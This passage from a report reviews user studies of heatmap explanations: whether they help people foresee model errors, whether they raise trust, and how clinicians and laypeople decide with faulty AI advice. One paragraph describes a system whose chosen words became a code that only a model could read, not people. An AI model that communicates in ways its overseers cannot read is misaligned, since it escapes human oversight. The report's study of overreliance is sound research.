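Belief bias probably affected the VQA studies as well. In a preliminary experiment for *It Takes Two to Tango*, 88 people with no experience of the network expected it to answer 75.46% of questions correctly, but its accuracy was only 61.52%. They were especially optimistic about questions with numerical answers, on which such networks did badly. Belief bias is less likely with the hotel reviews that Arora and colleagues used, because people can tell fake reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time and so have few firm beliefs to rely on.

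### Current models

There appears to be no study of whether attention heatmaps from a current vision-language model help people predict its failures. The networks in the VQA experiments chose from lists of 1,000 to about 3,000 answers, whereas current models write free text and are wrong much less often. The old results, whether positive or negative, may not hold for current models.

Recent work has studied other questions or other kinds of explanation. *GLIMPSE* (2025) introduces a heatmap method for large vision-language models and tests it on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but it compares the heatmaps with human maps recorded by Das and colleagues, so the comparison measures plausibility. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asks people to predict a current model's behaviour before and after they see an explanation, but the explanations are the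 model's own sentences, not heatmaps.

Some researchers replace the human participants with a second model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains two copies of a network to predict another network's outputs, one with highlighted words and one without, and uses the difference in accuracy to estimate how useful the highlights would be to people. This is cheaper and easier to scale than a human study, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanations. Treviso and Martins ran into a related problem when they trained a system to choose words that would help a simple model guess the label for a pair of sentences. The model guessed correctly 93.5% of the time from those words, while people managed 58%, because the words had become a code that only the model could read.

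A new study with people would also have to account for how rare errors are. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and a heatmap helps its reader catch half of the 50 errors but also makes them doubt 4% of the right answers. The reader would catch 25 errors and judge 937 answers correctly overall. Someone who always guessed "correct" would catch no errors but judge 950 answers correctly. Whether the heatmap is worth using depends on how much harm an error does, but it would look like a failure if the study measured only accuracy.

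## Whether heatmaps raise trust

People often justify heatmaps by saying they make users trust a model more. A heatmap could raise trust without helping anyone predict the model's errors, but more trust is a benefit only if the model deserves it. The evidence that heatmaps raise trust is weak and inconsistent. It also has little bearing on attention heatmaps, because only one of the studies below clearly displayed a model's attention weights, and its participants rated helpfulness, not trust.

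### What the early experiments compared

*Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method of that name, describes an early experiment on trust. Fifty-four Mechanical Turk workers saw maps from two image classifiers, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for images on which both had predicted the same object. They rated which classifier was more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16. The average score was 1.00 for maps made with guided backpropagation, another gradient method, and 1.27 for maps that combined it with Grad-CAM.

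People could therefore tell from the maps which classifier was better. But this doesn't show that maps raise trust, because nobody rated a classifier without seeing a map, and the scores only compared the two classifiers. Suppose people trusted both classifiers at 5 out of 10 before seeing any maps. If the maps raised their trust to 8 for VGG-16 and 7 for AlexNet, or lowered it to 4 and 3, the difference would be the same.

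The result may also depend on the better classifier happening to have the clearer maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that people can trust a less accurate classifier if its maps look cleaner. They trained some classifiers normally, some on images altered to fool them (adversarial training), and some with adversarial training plus a step that smoothed the network's activations. The two changes made the gradient maps sparser and less noisy. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision looked at maps for 20 images and rated, from 1 to 5, whether each map made them trust the classification. The table gives their average ratings, with accuracy on one of the two sets of images.

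| Training | Trust rating | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.02 | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.8% | 53.9% |

The students gave higher trust ratings to the classifiers that made more mistakes on ordinary images. Those classifiers performed better on altered images, but the students did not know which classifier had produced which map. They seem to have based their ratings on how clean the maps looked, and many described the maps from normally trained classifiers as "too noisy".

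Two other studies asked people which of two maps they preferred and interpreted the answers as trust. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) asked which map best described the object in a photograph, but this measures plausibility. The new method got about 44% of the votes and Grad-CAM about 22%, and the rest were ties. *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (2020) asked ten people which of two maps made them trust the system more, and Grad-CAM beat LIME by 80% to 20%. They had to choose one, so the experiment would have produced a winner even if both maps had lowered their trust.

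### Maps presented as the AI's attention

Maehigashi and colleagues included people who saw no heatmap. In their main experiment, 209 participants each judged 50 images with the help of an AI. Some looked for obesity, which was easy, and others for drowsiness, which was harder. After every ten images, they rated how well certain words described the AI. Ratings for words such as "reliable" and "skilled" measured cognitive trust, and ratings for words such as "secure" and "comfortable" measured emotional trust.

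Maehigashi and colleagues made the Grad-CAM maps with networks they had trained to produce either clear or confusing ones. For the clear maps, they removed the backgrounds from the images so that the networks could not rely on the backgrounds. In a preliminary experiment, 129 other people rated how well they could interpret the maps, from 1 to 5.

In the drowsiness task, when participants had to accept or reject an answer that the AI had already given, displaying a map lowered both kinds of trust, while greater interpretability raised both. The analysis estimated these two effects together, so neither is the whole effect of seeing a map. If displaying a map lowers trust by *a*, and each point of interpretability raises it by *b*, then a map with an interpretability score of *s* changes trust by

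$$\Delta = -a + b\,s$$

If *a* were 0.6 and *b* were 0.2 (invented values), a map that scores 2 would lower trust by 0.2 and a map that scores 4 would raise it by 0.2. The negative effect of "just displaying the heatmaps" therefore applies to a map that scores zero, which the rating scale did not allow. It is safer to conclude that confusing maps can reduce trust and that clear maps do better.

Even this conclusion rests on weak evidence. The study had 24 groups of about nine people, and the analysis counted each person's five sets of ratings as separate observations, which overstates the precision of the results. The paper is also inconsistent about the obesity task. Interpretability affected emotional trust there according to the results section, but had no effect according to the discussion. Lower trust may also have been the right response, since people in the preliminary experiment were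 more accurate than the AI in both tasks.

### Attention weights shown to medical experts

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues tested real attention heatmaps with five medical experts. Each expert sorted 200 research articles by study design, such as systematic review or randomised trial. The transformer XLNet suggested a category for each article and gave its predicted probability. In three of the four conditions, the screen also marked the words of the abstract according to their attention weights, averaged over the heads in the last layer.

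After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the marked words had been. The averages ranged from 1.57 to 2.58, depending on the kind of article and the style of marking. The predicted probability scored above 4 for every kind of article.

The experts did not rate their trust, so the heatmaps could have raised it without seeming helpful. The low ratings may also have had little to do with attention itself. Averaging over heads can hide the few that matter, as the experiments on text and image models showed. The experts may not have needed an explanation either, because abstracts often state the study design and XLNet was highly accurate, with an F1 score of 0.97. The five experts rated 1,000 articles in total, but with so few raters, the averages could reflect the tastes of one or two people.

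### Attribution maps under the name of attention

*Attention cannot be an Explanation*, by Arjun Akula and Song-Chun Zhu, reports a larger experiment with 180 people in nine groups. One group saw only a bird classifier's predictions, and each of the others also saw one of eight kinds of explanation. The paper calls five of these "attention based": Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. All five produce attribution maps. The classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layer, so the experiment cannot settle whether attention can be an explanation.

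The paper's measure of trust is also unusual. Participants first studied the classifier's predictions and then guessed which images it would get right. "Justified positive trust" is the share of the classifier's right answers that participants expected to be right, and "justified negative trust" is the share of its wrong answers that they expected to be wrong. The paper defines reliance as proportional to the sum of the two. Someone who thinks the classifier is always right scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who thinks it is always wrong scores the reverse, so both get the same reliance score. These measures test how well people predict the classifier's failures, so they cannot show whether people's trust went up.

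On these measures, none of the five groups with attribution maps differed significantly from the group without explanations. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so readers can't tell how large a difference the experiment could have missed. Akula and Zhu found that people were dissatisfied with the maps, rating their usefulness between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The other three kinds of explanation, which named important concepts or showed what would change the answer, scored between 6.1 and 7.4.

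In a further test, participants rated the reliability of three networks, from weakest to strongest AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on images that all three had classified correctly. People who saw attribution maps were no better at telling the networks apart than people who saw no explanation. This conflicts with the result in *Grad-CAM* and adds to the doubt about whether people can generally recognise a better model from its maps.

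### Faithfulness and prior knowledge

An expert can check whether a map highlights the right place, but a layperson often can't. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, used this difference to study whether trust depends on a map's faithfulness or on its agreement with prior knowledge, which is a form of plausibility. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors for three tasks:

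- Telling male monarch butterflies from female ones. Only the students learned how to do this, so they were the experts.
- Telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar butterfly. Both groups learned how.
- Telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Neither group had any teaching, so the doctors were the experts.

For each task, participants saw four images, each supposedly classified by a different model with 97% accuracy. Each image came with a hand-drawn map that coloured either the right area or a wrong one, and an invented "F-score", which participants learned to read as a measure of faithfulness from 0 to 1. The F-score was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. Participants then rated whether they would recommend each model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

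The table shows how much the average recommendation changed when the map coloured the right area instead of a wrong one, and when the F-score was high instead of low. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Participants and task | Right area, if F-score high | Right area, if F-score low | High F-score, if area right | High F-score, if area wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople (doctors), butterfly sexes | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
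| Experts (students), butterfly sexes | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Laypeople (students), X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Experts (doctors), X-rays | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |

In the task with monarchs and viceroys, where both groups were experts, each group responded strongly to the area (0.95 to 1.63) and hardly at all to the F-score (−0.11 to 0.30).

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on agreement with what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong. One doctor reported checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy". The evidence about laypeople is much weaker, since only one of their four responses to the F-score was significant and the students hardly reacted to anything on the X-rays. The doctors may also have responded somewhat to the F-score. Their increase of 0.82 had a p-value of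 0.0026, which narrowly missed the threshold of about 0.0014 after correction for the study's 36 tests.

Rejecting a model is reasonable when a faithful map shows that it used the wrong area. If the map is unfaithful, its colours reveal little about the model, so the area should hardly matter. Yet when the doctors could see from a low F-score that the map described the model badly, their response to the area fell only from 1.81 to 1.11.

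Han and colleagues think laypeople are right to focus on faithfulness. But a high F-score shows only that the map describes the model well, and a well-described model may still be bad. A faithful map of the newspaper's classifier would highlight J.M.'s signature, and that would be a reason to trust the classifier less.

Heatmaps don't ordinarily come with an F-score, so most readers have only the coloured area to judge by. Everyone in the experiment saw a map, so the results cannot show whether having one raises trust. They do suggest that an expert's trust will depend on how plausible the map is.

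### Highlights made by people

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared attribution maps with highlights made by people. Their 136 participants each judged eight answers to questions about short passages, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw words highlighted by integrated gradients or by a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Others saw words that people had highlighted earlier in the study to justify their own answers, or saw only the answer marked in the passage. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

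Participants found the human highlights more helpful than either kind of attribution map. The difference from integrated gradients was 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Yet trust in the AI and satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups. The human highlights did not describe a model's computation, so faithfulness cannot explain their higher ratings. Marking only the answer was about as helpful, which suggests that people mainly wanted to find the relevant sentence quickly.

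The helpfulness ratings were also a poor guide to performance. People who saw highlights from integrated gradients, which got the lowest ratings, judged 81% of the answers correctly, compared with 79% for people who saw no highlights and 72% for those who saw human highlights. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

Among the 106 participants who saw an explanation, including some who saw written ones, those who reported more trust performed worse, with a correlation of −0.38. This does not show that trust caused the worse performance, because Pafla and colleagues asked about trust at the end, when people who had noticed more errors had good reason to report less of it. The correlation also depends on the model's high share of wrong answers, because trusting a model that was usually right would do little harm and the correlation might well be positive.

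### Colours, bars and long words

The way a heatmap displays the weights also affects how people judge it. Carvallo and colleagues showed the weights as a coloured background behind each word, as the brightness of the text, or as a bar under each word. The experts found the bars the least helpful, even though people can generally compare lengths more precisely than shades of colour. The table gives the average ratings for the comparisons that Carvallo and colleagues highlight.

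| Kind of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

The experts also reported more frustration with bars (49.4 on a standard workload questionnaire) than with background colour (30.3) or plain text (27.8). These differences are very uncertain because there were only five experts and the standard deviations were 16 to 25. Plain text was also what the experts were used to.

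People may prefer colour even though it distorts what they read. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with coloured words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model. In the main study, 50 people rated words in 150 English sentences, which were coloured at random to separate the effect of the colour from the effect of the word. The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers, and then with 60 people who saw English sentences coloured by integrated gradients.

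Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the maps. Word length also affected the ratings in all three studies. In the main study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which probably explains the rise. A word's position in the sentence affected ratings only in the German study.

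People's own opinions of which words matter also influenced their ratings. In the main study, they gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning, whatever the colour. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they could not see why it would be important. This is a problem for anyone using a heatmap to find a model's faults. If a faithful map coloured "J.M." and "wasted" equally, readers might well conclude that "wasted" had mattered more, because it is longer and more negative.

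When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bars, each drawn in a separate area of equal width, the effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained. Bars can therefore be easier to read correctly but less popular. The two studies used different bars, tasks and participants, so they do not establish that the same person would read bars better but like them less. They do show that asking people how helpful a map is cannot replace testing whether they understood it.

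### Why the studies disagree

How a heatmap affects trust depends partly on what it shows and how accurate the model is. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert varied both in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019). Their 286 participants labelled tweets as offensive or not with the help of a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw the four words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. The table gives each group's average score on a trust questionnaire.

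| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Highlights did not raise reported trust in any of these conditions, and the classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Faithful highlights reduced trust in the 97% classifier but had no effect on trust in the 76% classifier, so the result of testing only one classifier would have depended on which one was chosen.

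Expertise also affects trust, but not always in the same direction. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average trust was 7.3 in an AI without explanations and 8.8 in one with them, higher than the 8.4 they gave their own manual work. The paper interprets this as misplaced trust. By contrast, the medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study found their heatmaps of little use. One possible reason is that the sleep specialists turned to explanations when they were unsure, as several commented, whereas sorting articles by study design may leave less doubt.

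Researchers also use "trust" to mean different things, and even similar questions can give different answers. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people rated a system as more reliable after seeing visual explanations (p = 0.005), but their trust did not rise significantly (p = 0.421). *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) infers trust from how accurate people think a system is, which could miss a change in how comfortable they feel with it.

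People's reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. With the 97% classifier, Papenmeier and colleagues' participants who saw the influential words highlighted reported less trust. But they switched from a right label to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of possible cases, compared with 6% for people who saw no highlights. Each person had about one chance to do this, so the percentages come from few cases, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous. In Maehigashi and colleagues' drowsiness task, people with more cognitive trust in the AI relied on it less. They had heard that the AI would learn from their answers, so some may have been trying to teach it.

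Finally, most of the studies were too small to detect a modest change in trust. An experiment that compares two groups of *n* people has an 80% chance of finding a difference of *d* standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, if

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 20 people per group, as in Akula and Zhu's experiment, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about 0.9 standard deviations (*d* = 0.9). With 15, as in most of Pafla and colleagues' groups, it is about 1. The trust scores in Papenmeier and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a difference of 0.9 standard deviations would be about 0.45 points, which is larger than any effect of highlights in their table. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 174 people per group, and none of these experiments had close to that many.

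## Decisions made with heatmaps when the AI is wrong

Stated trust and behaviour can differ, so a more direct test of a heatmap is to have people make decisions with an AI that is sometimes wrong and see which advice they follow. Nearly all such experiments used attribution maps, most often from Grad-CAM, rather than attention weights.

Findings about how people react to Grad-CAM maps probably apply to attention heatmaps too, because the two look alike. Findings that Grad-CAM maps exposed the AI's errors are harder to apply, because they depend on the colours looking odd when the model is wrong, and the two kinds of map may differ in how often that happens. In the occlusion tests on medical models, attention was almost unrelated to the regions that affected the answer, so a benefit from Grad-CAM maps is weak evidence that attention heatmaps would help.

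### More null results than benefits

*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review by Romy Müller, covers 68 user studies of attribution maps for images, more than half of which used Grad-CAM. In 47 of them, researchers compared people's performance with and without maps. Of these, 33 reported a null effect, 26 a benefit and 14 a cost. The numbers add up to more than 47 because many studies found different effects across conditions or measures.

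Müller warns against drawing strong conclusions from these counts, because a study with many helpful conditions and only one harmful condition adds one to each total. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis, so some of the benefits and harms were probably due to chance.

In several studies, heatmaps made people agree with the AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. Cau and colleagues (2023) found that people with heatmaps agreed more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. In a study by Sayres and colleagues (2019), heatmaps led medical experts to see disease in normal images.

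More agreement can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right with probability *p*, and people accept a share *a* of its right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a correct decision, people's accuracy is

$$p\,a+(1-p)(1-w)$$

A map that raises both *a* and *w* by *t* changes accuracy by (2*p* − 1)*t*. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the map makes people accept 5 percentage points more of its answers, right or wrong, accuracy rises by 3 points, so the map looks like an improvement even though people follow more wrong advice. If the AI is right 40% of the time, the same map lowers accuracy by 1 point. Overall accuracy alone can therefore hide overreliance, so researchers need to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

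### Deliberately biased models

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, regulators hoped that explanations would let clinicians notice when a model's reasoning was faulty. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university tested whether they do in a randomised experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients.

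Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They had no AI advice for the first two patients. For the next six, they saw an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used most.

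The biased models relied on irrelevant information. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Anyone who understands these heatmaps can see the model's fault, as with the map that highlighted J.M.'s signature.

Without AI advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

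| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard advice raised it, and heatmaps did not significantly reduce that loss. The estimated reduction was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, but clinicians who saw heatmaps with the biased advice still lost a lot of accuracy. With the standard model, heatmaps added only 1.5 points, and the intervals for the two estimates overlap widely.

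Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faulty maps obvious and expected clinicians to disregard the accompanying predictions. The biased advice mainly lowered specificity, as clinicians diagnosed more conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour attributed the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both what a heatmap is for and what each one shows. A clinician who takes colours over the bones as a rough indication of the chest, or who never looks closely at them, will not realise that the prediction should be disregarded.

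The patients without AI advice always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the changes from the starting level. Either would have affected both groups alike, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the changes themselves. The clinicians were younger than average and took part through an online survey, and they might look at a heatmap more carefully when treating a real patient.

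### When the explanation and the advice differ in quality

The Michigan experiment paired wrong advice with maps that looked wrong. In practice, wrong advice may also come with a convincing map, and good advice with a strange one. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied all of these combinations with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists.

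Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Their ratings did not measure faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four situations:

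| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Can reveal the error | Can make the error convincing |
| Right advice | Can cast doubt on good advice | Can confirm good advice |

Accuracy over all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four kinds of display, but this average combined gains and losses. When a good explanation came with right advice, or a poor explanation with wrong advice, the map and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over the advice alone (4.3 in another passage of the paper). The combination was also 4.5 points better than the map alone, which implies that the map alone was only about 1.8 points better than no explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with the map than without it.

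Text explanations alone produced the most overreliance. When the AI's advice was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a heatmap. This does not show that heatmaps protected people better than advice with no explanation. When the advice was wrong but the text was relatively correct, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

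People nevertheless ranked the text first on average and the map last, slightly behind no explanation. They also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were designed to be equally accurate. This low opinion may be why the maps caused less overreliance. In the earlier study, medical experts also gave attention highlights low ratings, but we can't tell from those ratings alone whether the highlights would have led anyone to follow wrong advice.

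A developer cannot count on the favourable combinations of advice and explanation. Wrong advice tended to come with less correct explanations, so a poor map was some sign that the advice was wrong. But Kayser and colleagues selected X-rays to include about as many poor explanations as good ones, and the balance in a hospital could be different. If a model often finds the right region and then misreads it, its maps will look correct beside wrong advice and make overreliance worse.

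### Wrong advice on mammograms

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues reported the most favourable clinical result in *European Radiology* in 2026. As AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes, six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first alone, then with an AI, and finally with the AI and its Grad-CAM maps. The AI graded each mammogram on a scale of suspicion like the one radiologists use. To create plausible errors, the researchers moved 30% of these grades by one category without telling the radiologists.

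The radiologists saw the AI's grade before deciding in half of the altered cases, and in the other half they saw it after a first reading, which they could then revise. The table gives the share of altered cases in which the wrong grade swayed them.

| When the advice appeared | AI alone | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After the radiologist's first reading | 33.9% | 17.2% |

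The rate fell by about half in both cases. Among the least experienced radiologists, it fell from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first. The most experienced were less susceptible, but even with heatmaps the wrong grade influenced them in about one case in six. An earlier study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues also found that wrong advice on mammograms could impair radiologists' performance at every level of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America.

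A serious weakness of Pesapane and colleagues' design is that the heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already worked with a faulty AI for 200 cases. The radiologists could have become more sceptical even without the heatmaps. A group that used the AI twice without heatmaps would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

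The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the advice came first, the wrong grade swayed the radiologists in 65 of 180 cases without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them, an odds ratio of about 0.38. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.56, a weaker effect. The study included only six radiologists, all from one hospital, so comparisons between levels of experience are based on two radiologists per level.

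The heatmaps may have been unusually helpful because the researchers created the errors by changing the AI's grade after the model had produced it. If a heatmap still reflected the original prediction, it could conflict with the altered grade, for example by showing little of interest beside a grade that suggested cancer. In a real failure, the same faulty computation usually produces both the answer and the heatmap, so they are more likely to agree. AuntMinnieEurope does not describe how the heatmaps for the altered cases were made, but such a mismatch would help explain why they worked better than those in Michigan.

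Heatmaps can't draw attention to places that the AI has missed. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 with false negatives from the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave false-negative suggestions, and eye tracking showed that they examined those images less. The AI used prompts, not heatmaps, but an uncoloured area of a heatmap could have the same effect. Müller reports such a case from a chess study by Puri and colleagues (2019), in which players could overlook important features that the map did not highlight.

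### Maps that clinicians value or reject

Two smaller studies suggest how clinicians use a heatmap and why it often has little effect on their accuracy. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to classify 200 suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant. The radiologists first made their own decision, then saw an attribution map made by occlusion, and then saw the AI's prediction with its certainty. They could change their answer after each step.

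| What the radiologists had seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mammogram only | 75.0% |
| Heatmap | 75.3% |
| Heatmap, prediction and certainty | 77.8% |

The heatmap alone made no significant difference (*p* = 0.84), but the full set of information did (*p* = 0.045). Three of the four radiologists still valued the heatmap for checking the algorithm. They reported that a prediction with 70% to 80% certainty could change their minds if the heatmap looked plausible. A plausible heatmap thus seems to have made them more willing to follow the AI, which helps when the AI is right but does harm when it is wrong.

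Changes that the radiologists based on the heatmap alone were wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% in Jungmann and colleagues' comparison. The map outlined the edge of a lesion, while the radiologists were looking for features such as distorted tissue. It showed them where the network had found evidence, but not whether that evidence pointed to cancer. The figures are not quite consistent, because accuracy rose by 0.3 points when a majority of wrong changes should have lowered it slightly, but the effect was small either way.

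Clinicians in the other study often rejected the maps. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 radiographers whose work includes writing diagnoses from X-rays. They viewed X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders, then Grad-CAM maps, and finally the AI's diagnosis of normal or abnormal. On images they considered abnormal, they disagreed with the location the map highlighted 45.8% of the time and fully agreed with it only 22.2% of the time. Yet their majority diagnosis matched the AI's in 26 of 30 examinations.

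A heatmap that highlighted an unexpected area was therefore a poor sign that the AI's verdict was wrong. A radiographer who rejected the AI whenever the map looked wrong would have rejected a lot of advice that colleagues agreed with. Kayser et al. found the same problem when strange explanations accompanied correct advice.

The radiographers trusted the AI more when they agreed with its map (rank correlation 0.58), which fits the earlier evidence that experts judge maps by what they already know. Trust was less closely related to agreement with the AI's verdict (0.37), and had almost no relation to whether they would change their diagnosis. They would definitely have changed it in only two of 216 decisions, and might have changed it in another 35. Rainey and colleagues had no group without maps, so their study can't show whether the maps caused this caution.

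### Faulty maps beside good predictions

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested whether people notice an obviously faulty heatmap. It used photographs of faces because everyone knows where a face is, while few people outside medicine know what a heatmap of an X-ray should look like. The study asked 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk, most of whom saw a model's prediction, to guess the ages of the people in the photographs.

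Some participants also saw an attribution map made with integrated gradients. The sound map came from the model that made the prediction and highlighted areas such as the eyes and wrinkles. Other participants saw a map from a different model, trained to rely partly on the background, or a random map that highlighted the edge of the picture. The predictions were equally good whichever map people saw. The last column of the table shows how reasonable and easy to understand people found the maps, on a scale up to 7.

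| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and sound map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and map from the background model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the predictions improved people's accuracy, but adding a map of any kind made no significant difference. People still rated a random map fairly highly. Some noticed that it was faulty and described the colours as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Others saw that the map had missed the face but accepted the prediction because the age sounded about right.

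Chu and colleagues also measured how far each guess was from the model's prediction. They call this trust, but in this report's terms it is reliance. Faulty maps did not significantly reduce reliance, even for photographs on which the model was inaccurate. With about 83 people per group, the study had a good chance of detecting a one-year difference but could have missed smaller ones. Presenting the model as a teammate called Pat, with no map, also gave an average error of 8.0 years.

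Ignoring the faulty maps was arguably sensible in this experiment, because the predictions beside them were good and people could partly check those predictions against the face. It shows that an absurd map did little to make people suspicious, but not that suspicion would have helped. In the Michigan study, the maps did describe faulty models, so suspicion would have been useful, but the maps still made little difference.

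### Accepting or rejecting a label

The balance of right and wrong answers affects the results of *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). The researchers showed 320 laypeople photographs with a classifier's labels and asked whether each label was right. Half judged photographs of everyday things from ImageNet, a standard collection, and half judged photographs of dog breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation.

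Two of the explanations were attribution maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that best preserves the classifier's score. Another group saw a map from a separate program that highlights the main object in any photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw three similar training images with the same label. The table gives the average accuracy on all the test images.

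| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neither attribution map made much difference, but similar images helped more. On dog images, people who saw extremal perturbation maps or similar images did significantly worse than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people can't tell similar breeds apart, and a map that colours a dog's body doesn't show which feature decides the breed. People who saw attribution maps or similar images tended to accept more of the AI's labels, including wrong ones.

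The classifier was right about only one third of the test images because Nguyen and colleagues had added many that it got wrong, including some adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool it. By the earlier formula, a heatmap that makes people accept 6 percentage points more of both the correct and incorrect labels would lower their accuracy by 2 points in this test. The same increase in acceptance would raise accuracy by almost 3 points if the classifier were right 73% of the time, as it was on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

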